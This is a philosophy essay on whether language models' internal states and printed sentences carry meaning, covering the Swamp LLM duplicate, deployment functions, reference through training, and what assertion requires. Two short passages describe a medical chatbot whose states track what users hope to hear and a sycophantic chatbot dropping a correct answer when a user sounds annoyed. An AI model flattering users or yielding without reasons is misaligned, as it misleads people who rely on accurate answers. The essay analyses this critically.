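In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, describes how this Swampman would walk away thinking he had just been in a seminar room, and could talk sensibly about whether to try for a career in philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman would have any thoughts, but critics of teleosemantics argue that Swampman seems to have beliefs, some of them false, although he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so content seems not to require a history of selection.

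Coelho Mollo and Millière tell a similar story about a language model. Developers train one model through pre-training and post-training. They then set another model's weights at random, as they do with any new model, and by coincidence every weight matches the trained model's. If each of 100 billion weights could take 65,536 equally likely values, the odds against this would be a number with about 480 billion digits. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the duplicate Swamp LLM (large language model) and conclude that none of its states represents anything.

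One of their reasons is that a model with no past has no causal or informational connection to the world. This is doubtful once somebody uses the model. When a user types "The keys to the cabinet", the duplicate's activations depend on the plural subject just as the trained model's do. Its answers about geography match the facts as often as the trained model's, so by Shea's definition they seem to carry information about it. The duplicate lacks only an explanation for the match. If Australia had made Sydney its capital, the documents and ratings would have been different, and so would the trained model's weights, but the duplicate would still answer "Canberra".

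Coelho Mollo and Millière's other reason, which is better, is that no process ever selected the duplicate's states for what they do. The states therefore have no functions, and there is no objective basis for calling some of the duplicate's answers correct and others incorrect. They compare the case to chimpanzees who hit typewriter keys at random and eventually produce a play by Shakespeare. The play's meaning comes from the people who read it.

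Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the duplicate's states functions. According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds a similar view and accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content at first.

This has the odd consequence that training can give a duplicate's states a function without changing any of its weights. Suppose the developers fine-tune the duplicate on a thousand questions about capitals, but its answers are already as good as training could make them. Training then has nothing to correct, yet the states behind the answers now have the function of tracking capitals, because they would have changed if they had led to wrong answers. The states that the duplicate uses for questions about medieval taxes would still represent nothing. A defender can accept this. An inspector who passes a thermometer does not change it either, but from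 then on its accuracy is part of the reason it is still in stock.

In a variation called Lucky Pre-Training, the second model does go through pre-training, and chance gives it the weights that the first model reached only after post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière credit it with only the content that pre-training can supply. In the first model, a state represents the capital because judges rewarded accurate answers. The same state in the second model would lack that content. This seems right, because the truth of the answer does not help keep the second model's weights in place. If most documents name Sydney as the capital, further pre-training would make "Canberra" less likely again.

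### Two laboratories

One objection is that the trained model and its duplicate work identically. A probe trained on one would work on the other, and an edit that changes the answer from "Canberra" to "Sydney" in one would do the same in the other. If researchers can explain the trained model's answer by its representation of the capital, the same explanation seems available for the duplicate.

Millikan and Neander answered the Swampman objection by considering what scientific categories are for. As Richmond explains, Millikan defines a real kind as a group about which people can make reliable inductions "not accidentally but for good reason". Humans and other animals resemble one another because of their evolutionary histories. Swampman resembles them only by luck, so he does not belong to the kind of thing that represents, just as he does not belong to the human species. His case therefore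 cannot show that representation is possible without a history.

Language models lend this reply some support. If a trained model names a hundred capitals correctly, we can expect it to do well on the next one, because the same training covered them all. A model with random weights that did the same would have succeeded by luck, and would probably get the next one wrong. The Swamp LLM gets it right only because we stipulate that it matches the trained model.

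Richmond agrees that nobody can derive the nature of representation from Swampman by treating him as an example of it, but thinks he is useful in another way. Scientists who study how toads catch prey show them moving pieces of cardboard. The cardboard isn't prey and lacks most features of a real worm or fly, so if the toad still snaps, the scientists conclude that it does not rely on the missing features. Swampman similarly lets philosophers remove selection history and see whether explanations in terms of representation still work.

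Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which man it has. Both laboratories study how their subject remembers things and finds his way around. It is hard to think of anything about these abilities that only the laboratory studying Davidson could explain. Some teleosemanticists answer that Swampman will have learned a little by the time he arrives, and so has a short history. Richmond replies that we could send him sooner. Besides, if so little learning is enough, it is unclear why these theories also appeal to evolution.

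With the two language models, such a test would certainly give both laboratories the same result, because they would receive identical files. Both would find the state that affects the answer about Australia and correctly predict the effect of editing it. Mistakes would be harder for them to explain, because a description of how the model works does not supply a standard that its states should meet. As Richmond suggests, scientists can describe behaviour as successful without referring to selection, but they then need another source for the standard. For a language model, the obvious source is the people who use it.

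### A thermometer on a mountain

People can put a device to a new use without changing anything about its past. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and about 1 °C lower for every 300 metres of altitude, because the air presses on it less. A climber with a thermometer, a stove and a pan can therefore estimate altitude in metres by the rule

H = 300(100 − T),

where T is the reading in boiling water. A reading of 95 °C then means about 1,500 metres, even if the maker sold the thermometer for making jam.

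The rule assumes normal air pressure. In stormy weather the pressure falls, so water boils at a lower temperature, and a half-degree difference changes the estimate by 150 metres. The thermometer reads 95 °C in every row of the table.

| Actual altitude | Air pressure for that altitude | Water's temperature | Reading as a temperature | Reading as an altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | Normal | 95 °C | Right | Right |
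| 1,350 m | Low | 95 °C | Right | Wrong |
| 1,500 m | High | 95.5 °C | Wrong | Right |
| 1,350 m | Normal | 95.5 °C | Wrong | Wrong |

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) suggests that the metal strip in a thermostat would seem to lose its function of measuring temperature if people used it for something else. The climber's thermometer still has that function, because the estimate depends on the column showing the water's temperature correctly.

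A hospital could redeploy a text predictor in a similar way. Until about 1990, many baby-care books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Doctors now recommend the back, because babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly. Suppose a base model trained mostly on older books continues "Put the baby to sleep on its" with "front". This is a good prediction of how such a book would go on, but the same output from the same model would be a dangerous mistake on a hospital's website for new parents.

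### Functions from deployment

Iwan Williams, the philosopher who proposed testing models on Australia and Nigeria, has a theory that fits this verdict. He presented it in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a July 2026 talk at the conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Etiological functions, such as selected-effects functions, come from a thing's causal history. Williams argues that human intentions are a better basis than etiological functions for the content of an AI system's states, because AI systems are artefacts that people make and use for their own purposes.

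He starts with the whole AI system, which has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens.

The parts then get their functions from the whole. If a system has the deployment function G, and one of its parts contributes to G by doing F, doing F is a function of that part. For example, if a state helps a chatbot answer factual questions by carrying information about capitals, carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so. A part can have a role function without contributing to anything the whole is supposed to do, but Williams builds a standard into the whole system's function, so a part that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning.

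These definitions don't refer to training, so if a hospital deployed the Swamp LLM to answer medical questions, the states that helped it answer them would have content immediately. The theory also seems to avoid the objection that training makes a chatbot track its raters' beliefs, since the hospital wants true answers whatever the raters believed.

However, deployment doesn't turn every state of a text predictor into a state about medicine. Suppose the base model answers 90 out of 100 parents' questions correctly because its states track what books usually say. Those states serve the hospital's purpose by tracking what books say, so that is their function by Williams's definition. The answer "front" doesn't serve the hospital's purpose, but the state behind it may have represented the books correctly. A state that helps by tracking raters' beliefs may likewise represent those beliefs correctly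 when the answer is wrong. Similarly, the mercury contributes to the climber's estimate by showing the water's temperature, and in stormy weather it can show that temperature correctly while the estimate is wrong. The hospital's intentions alone don't reveal how an internal state helps, so someone has to investigate that to find out what the state represents.

### Parts that engineers do not understand

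Engineers who train a language model, unlike those who designed the coin tester, usually don't know what its parts do. According to Williams, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no intention-derived functions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. This is a natural conclusion on a theory like Houkes and Vermaas's, in which people can give a thing a function only if they have justified beliefs about what it can do. An engineer can't have such beliefs about a state that nobody has discovered.

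Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Williams concludes that forming the structures was a function of the minerals, and that parts of a network can have functions in the same indirect way.

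The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly for a reason Williams does not want. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because earlier concrete had lasted. If so, the minerals also have a selected-effects function, because what they did in earlier concrete helps explain why builders kept including them. The two theories differ on the first batch, whose minerals already had the function of forming plates on Williams's account, even though there was no earlier success to explain their inclusion.

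That verdict is less obvious. Suppose a piece of chewing gum falls into a radio and happens to hold a loose wire in place. The gum now helps the radio play music, which is what the radio is supposed to do, but most people would call this a lucky accident and not the gum's function. Williams could answer that the gum is not part of the radio, or that it becomes a part with a function when a mechanic notices it and leaves it there. The second answer makes the function depend partly on history. The difficulty hardly arises for an ordinary trained model, since training kept its useful states partly because they were useful. In the Swamp LLM, every useful state is there by accident, like the gum.

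### What interpretability researchers need

Williams's main reason for preferring deployment functions comes from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models. Researchers attribute content to a model's states because they want to predict when it will fail, correct its behaviour and make it serve people better. Williams argues that these aims have little to do with the past. The researchers want to know how a state affects the model's performance in its current use, which may differ from what it was trained to do.

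Other descriptions of the field partly support this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes it as a search for the mechanisms by which a model works, and *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that society needs this kind of understanding for purposes such as safety. Neither aim obviously requires a record of how the model was made or an appeal to deployment functions. Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, describes the common view that researchers explain a network by dividing it into parts, identifying each part's function and showing how the parts interact. Role functions might be enough for such an explanation. Williams's stronger point is that role functions cannot explain what makes an output a failure, and researchers who want to prevent failures need to know what counts as one.

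Some researchers also study models they have no practical use for. Coelho Mollo's *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) observes that people increasingly treat large networks as worth explaining in their own right, not just as useful tools. The purpose a company sells a model for may be irrelevant to this work.

A device's history can matter even when the aim is practical. Suppose a medical chatbot has a state that tracks what a user hopes to hear, because earlier users gave a thumbs-up to flattering answers. The hospital did not deploy the chatbot to flatter anyone, so tracking these hopes is not a deployment function of the state. A researcher who wants to predict bad advice still needs to know that the state tracks them and that further training on users' ratings would strengthen it. Williams could call the state a defect, and from the hospital's point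 of view it is one. But the state can also misrepresent what a particular user hopes to hear, and the training history explains that error better than the hospital's purposes do.

### A machine for true horoscopes

An astrologer sincerely wants to tell people their future and builds a machine to do it. Customers type in their date of birth, the machine works out where the planets were on that day, and it prints a forecast, such as "You will receive unexpected money on Thursday". Suppose that 2% of people receive unexpected money on any Thursday, and that the machine prints this forecast for 200 of its 10,000 customers. About 4 of these 200 get some money, and so do about 196 of the other 9,800, which is also 2%. In other words,

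P(money | forecast) = P(money) = 0.02,

so the forecast carries no information about who will get money.

Under Williams's definition, the machine still has the deployment function of stating true horoscopes, because the astrologer designed it to do that. The 196 customers who waited in vain can fairly complain that their forecasts were false. As with the tea leaves, an intention and a way of reading the result are enough for this.

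Good intentions are not enough to give the parts of the astrologer's machine content about the future. A part can inherit the function of carrying information about a customer's money only if it helps the machine state truths by carrying that information, and no part does. The part that calculates Jupiter's position carries information about Jupiter, but not about any customer's future. The astrologer could assign the function directly by labelling a dial inside the machine "money", just as Dretske's engineer could give a metal strip the function of indicating damp even though the strip could not do it. The dial would then have derived content. Nobody labels the states of a language model in this way, so good intentions about the whole model cannot give its parts content without an informational link. For example, a chatbot asked for next week's winning lottery numbers may print six numbers,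 which may be wrong, but it contains no state with the function of tracking the draw.

A designer may also misunderstand a link that does exist. Suppose the machine prints "You will do well at school" for children with birthdays in September and October. In England these children are among the oldest in their class, and on average they get somewhat better results. The forecast therefore carries information, though not because of the planets. The part that registers the date of birth helps the machine make true forecasts by tracking a child's age relative to her classmates. If the minerals in Roman concrete had a function that the Romans could not have imagined, then tracking relative age is a function of this part, even though the astrologer would credit the stars.

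### Whose content it is

Content that depends on deployment is not original content, because it depends on people's purposes. If the hospital sold its text predictor to a publisher of historical novels, the answer "front" might be right for a scene set in 1975. One copy of a model can serve both customers within the same minute, and identical activations would then help produce a mistake for one and a good sentence for the other. Williams's definition refers to designers, deployers and users, who can want different things. For example, a user may be trying to get bad advice from the hospital's chatbot as a joke. The theory therefore needs a rule to decide whose purpose counts, such as the priority that Houkes and Vermaas give to socially established plans.

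This dependence differs from dependence on interpretation. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* distinguishes a representation for someone, such as a squiggle that a reader takes to stand for something, from a representation *per se*, which has the function of representing within a larger system. A state with a deployment function has features of both. Nobody at the hospital reads the model's activations or needs to know that they exist, and researchers who try to find out what a state tracks can get it wrong. But the state's function still depends on what the hospital wants from the whole model. Deployment therefore provides only part of what Coelho Mollo and Millière are looking for, which is meaning that does not depend on outside interpreters.

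The LessWrong essay *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests how a standard could belong more fully to an artefact. Some devices contain mechanisms that compensate for disturbances and so keep the device's states tied to the same thing. The essay argues that these mechanisms imply what would count as a failure, even without anyone's explicit intention. For example, an altimeter might use weather reports to correct for changes in air pressure. The corrections make sense only if the device is tracking altitude, and an engineer who found it without a manual could work this out.

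A medical chatbot could similarly check each draft answer against current guidelines and discard any that conflicted with them. It would discard "front" no matter who was using it, which the novelist would find a nuisance. Designers would have built this check, so their purposes would still explain why the chatbot has this standard, just as the sleeper's purposes explained what Dennett's robot was for. But a new owner could no longer change the standard just by deciding to use the chatbot for something else, and would have to alter the chatbot itself.

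## A chatbot's sentence: public words, inference and assertion

Parents who use the hospital's website read a sentence such as "Put the baby to sleep on its back" and never see the model's activations. The sentence's public words seem to get their meanings from English.

The same is true of the numerals on many instruments. When a thermostat displays "70.3 F", its makers did not have to decide what "70.3" or "F" would mean. They only had to connect the display to the sensor so that the right numeral would appear. If the thermostat is in a hallway that is at 65 °F, the display is false, and people can tell this without knowing how the sensor works. An engineer could check all 1,000 possible readings of a three-digit display, from 00.0 to 99.9, but nobody could check every possible output of a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Most of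 these are gibberish, but chatbots still print many sentences that their developers never considered.

### Devices that people design to state truths

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that the chatbot and the thermostat are nevertheless alike. His thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", and he counts this as a truth although the thermostat has no intentions. Another example is his printer's notice that its cartridge is getting low. People designed both devices to state truths, and the devices do so when they work as intended. The designers of ChatGPT likewise wanted it to answer questions with true sentences, so its sentences are also true or false.

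The designers need not have had any particular sentence in mind. Wheeler imagines that he and his son, who are both named Samuel, share an email account and get messages from their bank headed "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is for only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. Wheeler attributes this to a shared intention of the bank and its customers that the name on such a message should refer to a particular customer. Marks without such a purpose, like the patterns in a sheep's liver that people once read as messages about the future, can be interpreted but are neither true nor false. Wheeler thinks this also holds for the sentences of an accidental duplicate of a language model, such as the Swamp LLM.

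A purpose can explain why a display ought to be true, but not what it means. The fortune-teller wanted her tea leaves to show the future, but she still needed a key to interpret their shapes. The thermostat's makers used the Fahrenheit scale as their key, and a chatbot's developers rely on English, so Wheeler needs to explain how the model's output comes to be English. Developers also want chatbots to do more than state truths. A chatbot that prints "The dragon landed in Canberra" in a story is working properly, and the sentence is as meaningful as any other.

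### Names passed on through training

For names, one such account starts from Kripke's idea that people refer through chains of communication. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads to people who have never met the child. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch imagines that Martha first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her he was not born in the United States. The only thing she has heard about him is false, yet she is talking about Obama when she repeats it.

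Kripke also requires a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention and has left the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that the condition serves only to keep later uses in line with earlier ones. A model's design can do this instead, because pre-training makes the model use words as its training text uses them. Koch concludes that the names a model prints refer to the people and places that the writers of that text were referring to. This claim does not address whether the model means anything by the names.

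Wheeler objects that pre-training uses its texts as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences about anything. Someone could similarly count how often philosophers write "and" without considering what they meant. Wheeler thinks a model handles a name more like a detailed description, and that it conjectures a referent from the details. Part of his evidence is what ChatGPT told him about how it works, which is weak support because ChatGPT was summarising what people have published about such models rather than observing itself.

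Koch's account also deals better with errors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. A model's training text might make the same mistake and contain little else about Peano. The model's sentence "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would still seem to be a falsehood about Peano, as it is when Lucy repeats it. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted the text's description of Peano, the sentence would be about Gödel, and true.

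A name can keep its reference without being processed as a name. A telegraph turns "Obama" into pulses and back, and the telegram still refers to Obama, although a telegram, unlike a chatbot's answer, has a sender. Koch also allows chains to begin within a conversation. If a user writes that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what to feed it, the chatbot can pick up the name from her message, and its "Napoleon" then refers to the aardvark.

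### Joining a language that already exists

The other words in a chatbot's sentence need explaining too. Jumbly Grindrod argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that theories of language are a better test of a model's outputs than theories of mental content. On many theories of language, much of a word's meaning comes from a community and its history.

Grindrod uses two of them. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name belongs to a practice with a public body of information. Producers can add to this information because they deal directly with the thing named, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models have stored enough information to be consumers too. Even without fine-tuning, some models do fairly well at tasks like labelling the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in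 the NHS" as a person, a place and an organisation. A consumer does use the name but depends on producers, so the view keeps part of Bender and Koller's point about the octopus.

The other theory, Millikan's, treats words and grammatical forms as devices that people keep copying because both speakers and hearers benefit from them. Statements, for example, have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and a particular statement has this function whatever its speaker believes. Grindrod's test is whether the function helps explain why the words appeared on a given occasion. It doesn't help explain the shape of a sentence that an ant happens to trace while crawling over sand. Grindrod argues that it does help explain a language model's words, because what words do for people affects where they occur in text, and training makes the model sensitive to this.

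An argument from Hattiangadi and Schoubye challenges that last step. A community could have a language with the same words and grammar as English but different meanings, and its members could happen to write the same texts as we do. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as ours and print the same sentences, so its outputs do not seem sensitive to meaning. But this shows only that the weights alone do not determine meaning, and on Millikan's theory the history of the words determines it. Photocopiers in the two communities would also produce identical pages with different meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful.

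Grindrod admits that words such as "that" remain a problem. Speakers point, use tone of voice, or rely on what everyone present can see to make clear what they mean, and a language model has little or no access to any of this.

### How a sentence applies a word to a thing

The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" applies a description to a city, which philosophers call predication. The list "Canberra, capital, Australia" does not, and is neither true nor false. If predication were something a speaker does in thought, a system without thoughts could not do it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) hypothesize that function determines predication instead. If a bank's program prints "high risk" beside an applicant's name, for example, then on this hypothesis the output's purpose makes it a classification of the applicant rather than just a pair of labels.

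According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever hold that a name in a system's output can denote whatever was the main source of the information the system received with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. This objection does not account for how current models work. As Grindrod explains, a model starts with one vector for each word or piece of a word, then repeatedly adjusts it in light of the surrounding text. By the later layers, the name in a letter about credit can have a quite different vector from the name in a report on a boxing match.

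A harder question for the hypothesis about predication is where the function comes from. If it comes from the bank's purposes, the bank's staff must already be able to think of an applicant as high risk. The hypothesis would then explain how a program's predication derives from people's, but not what predication is. If the function comes from training, the problem of the raters returns, because a program trained on loan officers' past decisions might be describing an officer's likely opinion rather than the applicant. Derived predication is enough to make a printed sentence true or false, so the first answer is adequate for chatbots even if it doesn't provide a general theory.

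### Whether meaning needs a speaker's intention

A review of *Making AI Intelligible* points out that the book starts from the premise that AI outputs have the contents they seem to have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject that premise, arguing that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita says this because she sees something there and takes it for an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. When a language model prints the same sentence, there is no intention to settle the meaning. They find the same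 dependence on intention in "she" and "tall", and extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else in another language.

The intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in one of these concepts, and not the other, having led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing similar, because it encodes "bat" in the same vector for both meanings. But this is true only of the vector the model starts with. If the vectors for the two meanings differ in later layers, and that difference affects which words come next, the model has something a little like Sita's two concepts.

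They also stress that a model only manipulates numbers, which might just as well encode proteins as words. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, answers that a description of neurons firing does not mention intentions either, yet people have them. This shows that describing a language model's mechanism is not enough to rule out intentions, though it does not show that the model has them.

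The claim that meaning always needs an intention is even more doubtful. Sita's case shows that a speaker's intention can override the context, but it doesn't show that context can't settle the meaning when there is no intention. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The question seems to settle which kind of bat the answer is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that readers give such an answer only an "ersatz meaning", by pretending that a competent speaker produced it and choosing the most useful interpretation.

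The thermostat makes it hard to accept that all of a chatbot's outputs are meaningless. Nobody intended this morning's "70.3 F" in particular. The makers intended only that the display should show the temperature in ordinary numerals. If that general intention is enough to give the reading a meaning, then the developers' general intention that a chatbot should write ordinary English should be enough for most of its sentences. A few may have no settled meaning, such as "A bat is stuck in the window" printed without any context.

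### Make-believe with machines

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but denies that users are confused. In his view, users are playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character talks to them. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by repeating what people typed and asking them about it. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could induce delusions, but Mallory compares the secretary to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

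People can learn facts through such games. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and so learn where the town is. Similarly, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false on Mallory's view, but we can still learn from it when to arrive.

Mallory also applies the idea to instruments. No programmer wrote out a pocket calculator's answers, and the calculator does not know what numerals are, but people cannot use it unless they treat the marks on its screen as numerals. Mallory also quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who wrote that we can ask a thermometer what the temperature is somewhere by placing it there, though Sosa presumably did not believe that a thermometer understands questions. For Mallory, what the marks mean depends on the game being played. Someone who wants to know which words a calculator can spell upside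 down is playing a different game with the same digits.

This account explains well what people are doing when they speak of asking a thermometer something, but not how they read one. A nurse can read 37 without imagining that anyone is speaking to her. If the patient's temperature is 38.5, the reading is simply wrong, like a misprint in a timetable, and not just wrong within a game. The game also depends on existing meanings, because a player has to know what the numerals stand for in arithmetic, or what the chatbot's words mean in English. Given these public meanings, imagining a speaker adds little. Make-believe fits better when the chatbot is playing a character, such as when a user asks it to answer as a pirate.

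### What an assertion needs

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a language model that prints "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. The sentence can be true even if the model has said nothing. If an exam has students mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" true or false, the sentence is false, but the examiner has not asserted it or made a mistake. Similarly, a base model may print the sentence about Sydney as an excellent prediction of how a document continues.

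In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to be able to assert things. First, its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning they are supposed to match how things are. A base model fails this requirement because its outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations. A model tuned for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, whether its sources support its answers), may meet it.

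The second requirement is that the agents a system interacts with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn base this on the view that assertion is a social practice with norms. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) compares assertion to chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, the norms of assertion are in force for a speaker only if others can sanction the speaker for breaking them, which requires them to keep track of the speaker's credibility. According to *Chatting with Bots*, even advanced chatbots fail the condition that concerns losing this credibility. A person with a reputation for lying usually minds that nobody believes her, whereas a chatbot that has sent one user to the wrong station answers the next user just as before.

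A thermometer meets the first requirement, since its readings are supposed to match the temperature. It fails the second because nothing matters to it, even though people can track its credibility, as when a hospital records which thermometers are accurate and throws away the bad ones. A chatbot tuned for accuracy likewise meets only the first requirement, which a base model does not meet. Retraining a chatbot that gives false answers seems closer to moving the marks on a thermometer's scale than to punishing it, since retraining changes the system without giving it any reason to be more careful. Also, the developers do the retraining, not the users who received the false answers.

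Someone may still have asserted something, because people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, as Butlin and Viebahn point out. If the hospital's chatbot tells a patient that the clinic opens at nine, it is natural to say that the hospital has told her so. If the clinic is closed when she arrives at nine, she can complain, and the hospital's reputation can suffer. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes reduces the hospital's responsibility but hardly removes it.

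*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested which rule language models apply when they judge what a fictional speaker, Robin, may assert. Nearly all the models allowed her to assert that a skywalk was not safe if she believed this, even when her evidence was against it. This fits the rule "assert only what you believe" better than the rule "assert only what your evidence justifies". A model can apply such a rule to Robin without making assertions or being subject to the rule itself, just as a person who knows the rules of chess can judge other people's moves without playing.

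### The thermometer, the parrot and the concept of red

Philosophers have used instruments to ask what a speaker needs besides reliable responses. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), David Armstrong compared knowledge that does not rest on inference to the reading of a good thermometer. Given how the thermometer works and the conditions it is in, it would not read 37 unless the temperature were 37. Likewise, a woman who sees that a wall is red knows that it is red if, given her condition and the laws of nature, she would not believe it unless it were true. Armstrong did not require her to know that she is reliable.

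Wilfrid Sellars had rejected this kind of view in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). For Sellars, saying "This is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker also knows that such reports are a good sign of green things. Crediting people with knowledge places what they say in "the logical space of reasons", where others can ask them to justify it. A thermometer cannot justify its reading, however accurate it is. The requirement seems too strict for small children, who apparently know that a wall is red before they know anything about how reliable their reports are.

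In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom turned the argument from knowledge to concepts. He considers a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot could be as reliable as any person, but it does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as a reason to say "That's coloured", or as ruling out "That's green". Brandom holds that having a concept is largely a matter of mastering connections like these, so the parrot is not applying the concept *red*. Unlike Sellars, he does not require speakers to know that they are reliable. It can be enough that other people know it and rely on what they say.

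On Brandom's view, a thermostat has no concepts, and neither does the parrot. The thermostat's "70.3 F" can still be false, because the people who read the display have the concept of temperature. A text-only chatbot has the opposite shortcoming to the parrot's. It easily handles the connections between "scarlet", "red" and "coloured", but nothing red ever causes it to print "That's red". A chatbot that also accepts photographs can handle these connections and print "That's red" in response to a photograph of something red.

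### Drawing consequences and keeping to them

A user tells a chatbot that a ball is scarlet. The chatbot answers that the ball is therefore red and not green, and it gives a reason when asked why. At least in what it prints, it draws inferences and gives reasons, which the parrot could not do. If making the right inferences were enough for meaning, these answers would settle the dispute about intentions in the chatbot's favour.

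Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that following the right pattern of inference is not enough to mean something by a word, even a word like "and". People who understand "and" infer "A and B" from the two sentences A and B, and can infer either one from "A and B". An electrical circuit can have the same structure. An AND gate's output is at a high voltage only when both inputs are, but nobody thinks the gate means anything by this. What the gate computes also depends on how people read the voltages.

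| First input | Second input | Output | If high stands for true | If low stands for true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |
| High | Low | Low | True, false: false | False, true: true |
| Low | High | Low | False, true: false | True, false: true |
| Low | Low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |

The fourth column is the pattern for "and" and the fifth is the pattern for "or", so the structure does not determine which of the two the gate computes. A chatbot's "and" does not have this problem if the chatbot's sentences already belong to English, because the word then has its English meaning. The chatbot's inferences are then evidence that it can use the word correctly, not the source of the word's meaning.

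Chatbots also revise what they have printed. Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney" and advises visiting the federal parliament there. When the tourist points out that the capital is Canberra, the chatbot withdraws its answer and changes the advice that depended on it. By contrast, when a thermostat's display goes from 70.3 to 70.1, the new reading replaces the old one without implying that the old one was wrong.

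But withdrawing a claim can also show a lack of commitment. A chatbot that tends to please its users may give up "Canberra" as readily as "Sydney" if the tourist merely sounds annoyed. Someone who is committed to a claim gives it up for reasons and otherwise defends it. Researchers could test for this by challenging a chatbot's correct answers, sometimes with good evidence and sometimes with only a complaint. If it backed down equally often either way, its revisions would not show that it was responding to reasons.

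Even a chatbot that passed this test might not be committed to anything in Brandom's sense. In a passage that Schlangen (2025) quotes, Brandom describes commitments as social statuses, "creatures of the practical attitudes of the members of a linguistic community". People are committed to what they assert partly because others treat them as committed, for instance by asking them to justify it. Users already treat chatbots this way when they ask for reasons or point out contradictions, so by this standard a chatbot could acquire commitments without any change to its weights. Schlangen adds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, which can range from mild annoyance to a loss of freedom.

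If a user points out a contradiction within a conversation, the chatbot has to correct one of its sentences or explain how both can be true. These small consequences usually end with the conversation. A doctor who tells one parent on Monday to put a baby to sleep on its back, and tells another on Tuesday to put a baby to sleep on its front, has to explain the difference. A hospital's chatbot can give the same two answers in separate conversations, each consistent in itself, with nothing to connect them, and the parents would complain to the hospital. A chatbot that remembered its past answers, and lost users when they turned out to be false, would be closer to the doctor's position, although Butlin and Viebahn could still ask whether the loss mattered to it.
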